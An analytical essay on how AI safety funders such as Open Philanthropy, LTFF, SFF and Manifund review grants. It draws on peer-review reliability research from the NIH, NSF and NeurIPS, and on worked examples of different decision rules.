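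Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's post that AI safety was too young for there to be general agreement on the value of anyone's work. Good research might therefore take years to become clear to outsiders. Cotton-Barratt had some experience of this, as MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to explain an idea to him and then succeeded more than a year later. He had also once thought decision theory was largely irrelevant to AI safety, but had come to see how it could matter. He still lowered his confidence when MIRI couldn't explain something, because he thought correct ideas are usually easier to explain well.

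Open Philanthropy planned to review MIRI in more depth after two years. Before renewing its support, it would probably want a stronger case for the research that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other benefit. The two years gave MIRI time to explain its research, but also meant funding work that most of the advisors doubted would be crucial.

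MIRI was also an unusually difficult applicant to assess because it worked outside universities on questions that few academics studied, and because the reviewers were judging past research instead of a plan. Reviewers would probably need less background to assess the deception probes, which use methods that many machine learning researchers know. A different twelve experts might have reached a different verdict on MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had no second group to compare them with.

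## How often do reviewers disagree, and do their scores predict results?

Researchers in other sciences have given the same work to separate groups of reviewers, a comparison Open Philanthropy couldn't make with MIRI's papers. Some have also checked whether the projects reviewers preferred produced better research. Both tests matter because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI safety, and the closest is from machine learning conferences, whose reviewers have much the same training as many people who judge technical safety proposals.

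### What one reviewer's score is worth

Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different reviewers agree when they score the same proposal. Scores vary partly because reviewers in general find some proposals more convincing than others, and partly because of who reads which one. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the proposals, and is normally between 0 and 1. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, 70% of the variation comes from things like a harsh reader, a misunderstood method or a strong opinion about the research agenda.

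The average of several scores is more reliable, because the reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers, the reliability of their average is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. Reliability rises to 0.68 with five reviewers and 0.81 with ten. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, which would take seven reviewers to reach.

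A funder that can find only two reviewers should expect their average scores to have a correlation of 0.6 / 1.3, or 0.46, with those of another, equally qualified pair. Suppose the funder supports the top fifth of its proposals, which is close to LTFF's approval rate in 2023–24, and the scores follow a bell curve. The other pair would then choose only about 41% of the same proposals. Picking at random would give an overlap of 20%, so the two reviewers do add information. With ten reviewers on each side, the overlap would be about 65%.

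Adding a second reviewer raises reliability by 0.16, more than any later reviewer does; the third adds 0.10 and the fourth 0.07. But the formula holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two people who trained in the same lab may both overlook the same flaw in a set of deception probes. Their similar scores will make them look reliable, but the second opinion will do little to correct the first. This is a danger in a field where most experts know each other.

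### Scoring the same grant proposal again

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported an experiment with 150 NSF proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. The researchers sent all 150 to new reviewers, using the NSF's mail review procedure, and found that the new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Physicists agreed with each other no more than social scientists did. Jonathan Cole thought some disagreement was natural, because proposals at the edge of a field deal with questions its members haven't settled.

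A later experiment seemed to show no agreement at all. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, using 25 proposals that the NIH had funded, some only after revision. The 83 ratings had an estimated reliability of zero, with a confidence interval that reached 0.14. The researchers concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

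Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that all 25 proposals had been funded. If reviewers can easily tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones, reliability will be high across all applications and close to zero among the funded ones. They estimated reliability above 0.6 in two datasets that covered the full range of applications, 72 from a biology review service and 2,076 from the NIH. Each application had about three reviewers, and 0.6 probably describes the reliability of their average score. If so, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.33.

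The objection explains the zero, but the zero is still a problem because funders often have to choose among proposals that have already passed a first selection. AISI's panel, for example, saw only shortlisted proposals and may have found it hard to agree on which were best.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used proposals with a wider range of quality. The NIH eventually funded all 48, but reviewers saw half of them in an original version that the NIH had turned down. They analysed reviews by 412 scientists, about 26 for each proposal. For overall impact, the average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

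Agreement also varied between criteria. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the lead investigator, perhaps because they could all count publications and earlier grants, which gives consistent answers even if it's a poor guide to the project. They agreed least about significance, where reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. In AI safety, significance includes whether the project would reduce the risk, which is a funder's main question. A panel may therefore agree about an applicant's record, disagree about whether the work matters, and produce a score that depends mostly on the record.

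The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), uses real funding decisions. The researchers collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 after removing incomplete or unsuitable records. A single reviewer's reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. To reach 0.75, the funders would need eight to 14 reviewers per application, but they averaged three to five.

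One of the four, the Kavli Trust, had just 12 reviewers, which makes it the most similar in size to an AI safety funder. Its single-reviewer reliability was 0.26. Nine of the 12 would have to read every application to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The table gives the reliability of one reviewer's score and of the average score from the usual number of reviewers. The figures for the Austrian Science Fund and for Cole, Cole and Simon's proposals come from later analyses that Erosheva and her colleagues summarised. The single-reviewer figure for Forscher and his colleagues' study was calculated from the reliability of an average score, using the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse.

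| Proposals | One reviewer | Average score | Reviewers per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 150 proposals, half funded | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | about 4 |
| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 proposals | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 3.5–4.7 |
| NIH, 48 proposals, all funded eventually | about 0.08 | 0.20 | 3 |
| NIH, 25 funded proposals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Reviewers do sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among expert reviewers for a large European fellowship scheme, even before they discuss the proposals, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good and so received similar high scores. But similar scores can be of little use for ranking proposals. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers but also the lowest reliability,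 because its applications all scored within a narrow range.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested its own reviewing. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test from 2021. The organisers chose 10% of that year's submissions at random and created a second copy of each, with its own reviewers and chair. The committees didn't know the copies existed. They made opposite recommendations on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews.

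Most papers fail, so two committees can easily agree by rejecting the same ones. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. Agreement looks weaker among the successful papers, as about half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so an organiser who saw only one committee would have thought the decision was easy.

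The two committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. Papers usually had at least three reviewers, so the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer. That is within the range for grant proposals, even though reviewers of a finished paper have results to check.

The committees agreed even less when they had to pick the best papers. One chose 29 of the 882 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They disagreed about these choices almost as often as they would have by chance. Beygelzimer and her colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary. AISI funded about 7% of its applications, while NeurIPS accepted about 26% of papers, so luck may well have played a larger part in AISI's decisions.

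Reviewers seem to agree more easily about rejections. In a study of biomedical applications, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. This is partly because one reviewer can rate a proposal fair and another rate it deficient, and both will still reject it. The same one-point difference between excellent and good can decide whether an applicant gets the money.

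Sending every proposal to two committees takes a lot of extra reviewing, and the 2021 experiment increased the organisers' need for reviewers by about 10%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates disagreement from ordinary review scores. It uses scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees choosing from the same papers. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021. One matching number from a different conference is limited support for the method, but a funder that keeps two or three separate scores for each proposal could try something similar without requesting more reviews.

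### Mistakes, standards and priorities

Suppose two reviewers give the deception probe proposal a 6 and a 3 out of 7. The reviewer who gave it a 3 may have noticed that all the examples of deception in the training data come from telling a model to lie, which the other reviewer missed. If so, the funder can resolve the disagreement by asking both reviewers to look at the data. But the low score might also come from someone who scores every proposal harshly, or who read this one at the end of a long day. Or the reviewers may disagree about whether reading a model's internals will ever catch deliberate deception by a capable system.

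Hesselberg and his colleagues use three terms for the differences between scores that don't come from a plain mistake. Level noise comes from reviewers who are consistently harsh or lenient. Pattern noise comes from how a particular reviewer responds to a particular kind of proposal. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores one person would give the same proposal on different days. "Noise" is a misleading word for some of these differences. A reviewer who has spent five years on interpretability and concluded that probes won't work has a reason to give a proposal on probes a low score, and would probably give it the same score next month.

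In Norway, differences in how harshly reviewers scored explained very little of their disagreement. When the researchers adjusted the scores to remove those differences, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. We can't tell from the scores how much of that was carelessness and how much was a considered difference of opinion.

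Experts whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject also disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Experts may notice more debatable points in a method, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. A funder can't count on two specialists to settle a question just because they both know the subject well, though this result doesn't show that specialists are worse reviewers.

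The NeurIPS organisers asked the people in charge of the committees why they had disagreed, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent thought their own committee had been right, and in 7% they thought the other committee had decided better. Some committees had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, as one of MIRI's reviewers did in 2016. Others disagreed about how much the contribution was worth, even when both had experts on the subject. The people who replied may have been unusually conscientious, which could make them more confident in their own committees.

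Even people who know a project equally well can disagree about its value. When the organisers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Beygelzimer and her colleagues report that Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who organised the 2014 experiment, attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion. Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* uses a simulation to argue that this subjectivity accounts for most of the difference between two committees' choices.

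Discussion can bring members of the same panel closer together without bringing different panels into agreement. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, slides from an earlier analysis of the NIH-style reviews, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After each panel had discussed the proposals, agreement among its members rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. At NeurIPS, discussion and replies from authors raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586.

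Averaging scores from more reviewers can reduce the effect of individual carelessness, but not of an opinion that most of them share. If nearly everyone in a funder's reviewer pool doubts the value of agent foundations, proposals in that area will average low scores even with ten reviewers, whether or not those doubts are correct.

### What is known about agreement in AI safety

The most direct evidence about priorities comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security. The list had 105 areas, too many for one person to rate, so each specialist rated only some of them. IAPS used the answers to rank the areas in a way that could guide investment, and described the survey as the first to measure expert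 priorities across such a comprehensive list.

This method gathers far more opinions about each area than a funder normally gets about a proposal. If every specialist had rated 20 areas, for example, each area would have had about ten ratings. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the average of those ratings would have a reliability of 0.81. But the average would only be a good measure of this group's opinion, and a different group of specialists might have other priorities. An area could also rank in the middle because half of the specialists consider it essential and half consider it pointless.

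The survey measures opinions about whole areas of research, but a reviewer has to judge one project. Two people can agree that monitoring AI agents is urgent but disagree about whether a particular plan for doing it will work. A funder could use a survey like this to decide what to ask for in a call for proposals, but it would learn little about how consistently its reviewers would assess the proposals it received.

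Coefficient Giving, LTFF and AISI have described how they review proposals, but their descriptions don't include how often two reviewers would reach the same decision. LTFF normally had no second independent score to compare. In the 2016 review of MIRI, several experts assessed the same papers, but there were too few papers, all from one institute, to give a useful estimate of reliability.

A funder could measure how often its reviewers disagree with fairly little extra work. If AISI had secretly given 10% of its 800 EOIs to a second sponsor, at half an hour each, the extra reviews would have taken about 40 hours. It could then have compared the sponsors' decisions before anyone discussed them. Eighty comparisons would show whether the disagreement was small or large, but they wouldn't give a precise rate, especially since sponsors rejected most applications. The sponsors' comments might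 also show whether they had disagreed about the method or about its importance.

Until a funder does this, the best guess for AI safety is probably the figure from other fields, about 0.2 to 0.3 for one reviewer. The figure could be higher because reviewers who share a background may agree more, and because precise criteria, like those Open Philanthropy listed in 2025, make some decisions easier. But most medical reviewers agree that the disease being studied exists, while AI safety researchers disagree about what kind of AI system will be dangerous and how, which could make the figure lower.

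### Do better scores predict better research?

The NIH has funded enough research for economists to study whether reviewers' scores predict results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Science in the Classroom has republished their 2015 paper with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* The NIH gives each application a percentile score by ranking it against others that the same committee has reviewed, and a lower score is better.

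Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year, and took account of the applicants' earlier papers, previous grants and institutions. A score about ten points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV. They were best at recognising exceptional work, as the same ten points went with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. The scores did not help to identify research that hardly anyone would cite.

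Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and came to a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

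These results are less contradictory than they look. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, and 15% of that is about 44. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to an enormous number of citations and many led to very few. A difference of 44 is easy to detect across a hundred thousand grants, but it barely helps predict how many citations a single grant will produce. Choosing by score will probably improve the overall results of a funder that makes thousands of awards, but a funder making 60 has far less reason to think that the 60th-ranked proposal is better than the 61st.

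Fang and his colleagues probably made the reviewers look slightly worse than they were. They couldn't adjust the citations for the year of the award, so they compared grants from the 1980s with grants from the 2000s. Their data also didn't identify the field, and reviewers shouldn't be expected to predict that some fields cite more papers than others. It was still reasonable to include only grants with good scores, since a funder doesn't need much help choosing between an excellent proposal and a terrible one. Fang and his colleagues suggested that reviewers could save time by identifying the best 20% of proposals and leaving the final choice to chance or to the agency's priorities.

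A good result is harder to define in AI safety. A paper on deception probes could attract hundreds of citations because the method is easy to use, even if it fails on the models that matter most. Another project might help a company fix a dangerous weakness without leading to a paper. Even if reviewers' scores predicted citations, a funder would still have to ask whether citations were related to reducing risk.

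### Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's grantmakers

Open Philanthropy has tested its staff's predictions in a different way. When recommending a grant, staff could record a forecast and their confidence in it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts across the organisation. Of the 1,345 that were ready to check, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

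Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff were somewhat better than guessing. Prieto measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 70% chance, the score is 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, about the same as untrained first-year participants in a well-known forecasting tournament.

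Staff were generally good at judging how confident to be. Events they gave about a 60% chance happened roughly 60% of the time. Only slightly more than half of their forecasts above 90% came true, but there were just eight of these. Their main weakness was that they couldn't distinguish very well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. Prieto reported that staff spent seconds or minutes on most forecasts, so more careful ones might have been more accurate.

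This is one of the few published checks on the judgement of a funder that supports AI safety, but the forecasts cover subjects as different as vaccine trials and hen welfare, and Prieto gives no separate score for AI. Forecasters usually judged for themselves whether their forecasts had come true. Some forecasts were about other people's opinions, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the recipient's work very good after two years. A correct forecast of this kind might show only that two people with similar views still agreed.

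A milestone forecast also leaves out much of what a reviewer has to decide. A grantmaker may correctly predict that a team will hire three researchers and finish its benchmark by December, but be wrong about whether anyone needed the benchmark.

### What happens to rejected proposals

Open Philanthropy recorded these forecasts only after approving a grant, and Li and Agha studied only research that the NIH had funded. Neither set of data can show how often reviewers rejected a project that would have done better than the ones they chose. Measuring that would require knowing what the rejected projects would have achieved with the money.

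Usually nobody learns whether a rejected proposal would have succeeded with funding. If a researcher who proposed deception probes gets no grant, she may take a job at a company and never build them. If she builds them on a smaller budget and they don't work, the reviewers may have been right to reject her, or she may have failed because she couldn't pay for enough computing. Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones therefore mixes the reviewers' ability to choose with the effect of the money. Li and Agha left out rejected applications for this reason. They still thought it unlikely that the NIH was systematically rejecting the best work, because better scores went with better results among the funded grants.

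Confidentiality makes the problem worse. According to Erosheva and her colleagues, US agencies have tried to withhold details of failed applications under exemptions from freedom of information law, partly to protect the applicants. Researchers therefore tend to study successful proposals, which are easier to obtain but differ less from each other. These smaller differences can make reviewers look bad at both agreeing with each other and predicting results.

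Rejected conference papers are easier to follow than rejected grant proposals, because the paper already exists. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to see where they eventually appeared and how often they were cited. More than a third were later published in other high-quality venues. Some authors had probably improved their papers in the meantime, so the reviewers weren't necessarily wrong to reject them.

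AI safety funders have occasionally created better comparisons by accident. The grants that LTFF put on hold in 2023 had met its managers' standard and lacked only money. Late contributions to AISI probably had the opposite effect, letting it fund projects it couldn't otherwise have afforded. If both funders kept their reviewers' original opinions, they could check a few years later what became of these people and projects, and whether proposals that narrowly missed or narrowly won funding did any worse than the favourites.

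## How much can one reviewer's opinion decide?

One favourable review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to follow a small, hesitant grant to MIRI with a much larger one. In 2017, the year after its twelve-expert review of MIRI, it recommended another $3.75 million over three years. It had not expected to reconsider so soon, and said the change was "largely the result" of two developments. A machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result that none of the external reviewers saw in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

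### One review and $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer but said the person was interested in AI safety, had a reputation in the machine learning community as an outstanding researcher, and was considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisors. Readers couldn't identify that advisor either, so part of the reviewer's authority rested on an anonymous opinion. Staff had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

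The advisors continued to disagree after the review. On balance, their opinions still left staff sceptical about the value of MIRI's research. But staff now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

This argument depends on the chance of an extreme result, which can rise even if most advisors remain unimpressed. Suppose an ordinary grant does one unit of good per dollar, while MIRI's research would do 100 units per dollar if it succeeded and none if it failed. MIRI is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If one review raises a funder's estimate from 0.5% to 3%, the grant's expected value rises from half that of an ordinary grant to three times as much, although the funder still expects the research to fail. An advisor who says the work probably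 won't be useful could accept this calculation.

A funder that asks enough people will find an enthusiast for almost anything. If each qualified reader had a 5% chance of admiring a worthless result, a funder that asked ten of them separately would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one admirer. Judging how much the review should have changed the staff's minds requires knowing how many similar people had studied logical induction and found it unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy didn't give a number. Its external reviewers in 2016 were unenthusiastic, but they had read other papers, so their reaction was weaker evidence against logical induction.

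Open Philanthropy also said it wouldn't generally offer any lab a comparable grant for this reason alone, and that the review mattered because staff already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective and history in the field. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 amount but still within the range of zero to $1.5 million that staff had thought they could justify then. The review seems to have moved the grant a long way within an already very wide range.

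A commenter named Dunja objected that Open Philanthropy had written far less about this grant than about another grant less than a seventh its size. Dunja asked for the evaluation criteria, and Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's identity. Dunja also noted that the logical induction paper had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and argued that a funder should invite competing projects and have a panel choose among them.

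The size comparison is between three years of funding and one year, but the rest of the complaint is harder to answer. Readers of the 2016 reviews could see why the experts disagreed about MIRI's papers, but in 2017 readers couldn't tell whether the reviewer had checked the proofs, compared the result with earlier work, or explained how it would make an AI system safer.

A panel wouldn't necessarily have made the reasoning public, since panels often keep their reviews confidential, but it might well have changed the decision. If Open Philanthropy had averaged the new reviewer's opinion of MIRI with its advisors' opinions, the sceptics would probably have outweighed the enthusiast.

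### Averages, champions and vetoes

A funder's decision rule can matter as much as its reviewers' opinions. For example, five reviewers might score two proposals from −5 to +5. They are divided over proposal A, but all of them mildly like proposal B.

| Rule | Proposal A: 5, 4, −1, −2, −1 | Proposal B: 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund if the mean is at least 1.5 | No (mean 1.0) | Yes (mean 1.6) |
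| Champion rule: fund if anyone gives a 5 | Yes | No |
| Veto: stop if anyone gives −2 or lower | Stops A | Doesn't stop B |

A funder can't choose proposals by veto alone, so it has to combine the veto with another rule. If this funder required a champion and also allowed a veto, it would fund neither proposal.

When a funder averages scores on this scale, one reviewer can change the mean by at most 10 points divided by the number of reviewers. With five reviewers that is 2 points, which can easily decide a close case. If the reviewer who gave A a −2 had given it +1, A's mean would have been 1.6, the same as B's. With two reviewers the limit rises to 5 points, so a small funder that averages scores can still give each reviewer a great deal of power.

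Adding reviewers makes an average score steadier, as the reliability formula implies, but it makes champion rules more permissive and vetoes stricter. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of giving a poor proposal a 5. With five reviewers, 23% of poor proposals will get at least one 5 and so have a champion. If each reviewer also has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a good proposal −2, a veto will block 23% of good proposals.

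Champion rules have another weakness, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can go ahead without the others, the most optimistic person makes the decision, and that person may be optimistic because of a mistake. This matters more when the mistake could do more harm. A funder can reasonably trust a lone enthusiast if the worst outcome of the deception probe project is a wasted $80,000, but has more reason to let one well-informed critic stop the project if it might also show developers how to train models that evade probes.

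Averaging reviewers' scores makes it hard to account for the argument that Open Philanthropy made about MIRI. A reviewer who thinks proposal A could be 100 times as valuable as proposal B still can't give A more than a 5. The score shows that the reviewer is enthusiastic, but not how valuable A would be if the reviewer were right.

According to Shrader (2023), science agencies typically base decisions on a simple average of reviewers' scores, although novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In an experiment, active biomedical researchers choosing between hypothetical projects tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed more. This shows that many scientists would accept more disagreement than their funders do, but not that the disputed projects would have produced better research.

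### One manager's score at LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used the same scale, from −5 to +5. Its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes the rule as of August 2023. The manager who investigated an application scored it, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. Neither of the two imaginary proposals would have passed.

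If nobody else scored an application, the average was the investigating manager's own score. This may have been common, since by default only one manager assessed an application and the chair then reviewed it. The fund's description doesn't specify whether the chair normally entered a score or just checked the manager's reasoning.

If the chair did score, that second score could decide the outcome. At a threshold of 2.9, an application that the manager scored at 4 needed more than 1.8 from the chair. A score of 1 from the chair, which is mildly positive, would lower the average to 2.5, and the application would fail. If the manager gave it a 5, it needed more than 0.8 from the chair. Scores of 4 and 1.5, which average 2.75, would have won a grant in June 2023 but not in August, when the threshold was higher.

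Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would pass the threshold, and took less care over the exact score when it was clearly above or below. The difference between a 4 and a 5 may therefore have meant very little when only one manager assessed an application, but it could have decided the outcome if a less enthusiastic colleague also scored it.

Some applications never received a full assessment. Bergal and colleagues report that LTFF approved 37% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first sight. This implies that the fund rejected about a quarter of applications at that first stage, when one reader's mistake was least likely to be noticed.

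For its grants in early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent voting with discussion until the managers reached a consensus. A manager who lost a vote could still persuade the others, or learn of a problem from them. By 2023, managers had little time for such discussions.

One manager's opinion of a research agenda doesn't have to decide the grant. Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on interpretability and on shard theory, which tries to explain how training gives an AI system its values. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's research, but he thought LTFF's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight from that approach than Habryka had thought possible. He particularly wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

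A score based only on Habryka's view of the agenda would have been much lower. The outcome therefore depended on how he understood his job as well as what he believed about alignment. Another manager with the same doubts might have rejected the application, and LTFF's scoring rule allowed either approach.

### How SFF turns opinions into money

SFF uses a system that gives much more power to enthusiasts. Its money in recent rounds has come from Jaan Tallinn, one of the original engineers of Skype. Tallinn, Habryka and Andrew Critch developed what they call the S-process, short for "simulation process", according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The main steps are:

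1. An applicant first seeks a Speculation Grant, an advance from one of the people whom Tallinn or an SFF advisor trusts to make such decisions. This normally guarantees a place in the round. Recommenders can also add an application themselves, but rarely do.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
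3. The recommenders meet, discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn enters estimates of his own, about how much he wants to rely on each recommender.
5. Software uses all these figures to simulate how the recommenders would spend the money. In one earlier round, each recommender's simulated counterpart took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant it considered most valuable at that point.
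6. Tallinn makes any final changes.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar given to the deception probe project at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The same recommender values the first dollar given to a training programme at 5, falling in a straight line to zero at $400,000. With $150,000 to spend, the software first puts $100,000 into the probes, which brings the value of another dollar there down to 5. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar would be equally valuable in either project. The probes end up with $110,000 and the training programme with $40,000.

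If a second recommender thinks the probes are worthless, the first recommender's $110,000 still goes to them. If the second recommender were as keen as the first, the probes would receive $132,000, only a fifth more. Once the second recommender had given the probes $110,000, another dollar for them would be worth only 4.5 to the first, who would start with the training programme instead. The software would then put about $22,000 of the first recommender's money into the probes and $128,000 into the programme.

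The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system, by design, generally favours grants that excite at least one recommender over grants that excite everyone, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who dislike a grant can publicly "disendorse" it, but that doesn't stop it. In 2024, for example, two recommenders disendorsed a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute that recommenders on one of the round's three tracks had supported.

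The S-process treats a project that a recommender considers useless much like one they consider harmful, since neither gets any of that person's money. Critics of a project have to persuade the recommender who favours it to drop it, and they sometimes succeed. In one earlier $9.6 million round, recommenders dropped several organisations that others thought would do harm. Recommenders in that round could at first keep a grant off the public list, but they unanimously gave up this power because people might have taken their silence for approval.

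SFF has since added a simulated thirteenth recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which takes an equally weighted average of the 12 real recommenders' estimates. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended in 2024, or about 9%. Pour Demain, The Future Society and a project called History Lab got their whole recommendation from it. Presumably several recommenders liked them, but none of the tracks ranked them high enough to fund them.

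For the next, larger round, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million, again from 12 people and the synthetic average. The synthetic average directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research organisation, but gave MIRI nothing. The three people on the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Tallinn set up that track to look for ways that AI could protect human freedom.

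The other recommenders may have thought further money would be more useful elsewhere once the Freedom Track had given MIRI $1.5 million, so that zero doesn't mean they rejected it. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, two of the six Main Track recommenders, also hold senior positions at MIRI, so they presumably took no part in assessing it. But the result shows that a few supporters can fund an organisation generously without convincing the whole group.

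Recommenders also differ in how much money they control. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to distribute the same amount, $2 million to $4 million each. Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender and makes the final decisions, so his opinion of the recommenders may be the most influential one in the process.

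The people who approve Speculation Grants can matter more than the recommenders. These grants are advances, and if one is larger than the final recommendation, the applicant gets the larger amount. In 2024, the recommenders set $32,000 for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, but its Speculation Grant was $480,000. The recommenders also seldom evaluate a project that none of the Speculation Grant approvers supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

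### Regrantors and golden tickets

Manifund goes further by letting regrantors "make grants solo", as it puts it, without waiting for a round or for anyone else's estimate. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* puts regrantors' budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. Regrantors are directly responsible for the quality of the grants they choose, and the money can reach a recipient in less than a week.

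A bad decision by one regrantor can waste only a small part of the money, because there are many regrantors and each has a small budget. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, or about $15,000 per grant. ARIA's programme directors also choose projects on their own judgement, but for much larger programmes.

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed, but soon runs out of them. This is a plausible reason to spread decisions among many people, though it also implies that regrantors will do worse as their budgets grow.

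Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research organisation that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, in what Manifund describes as that funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if its contribution had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had spent.

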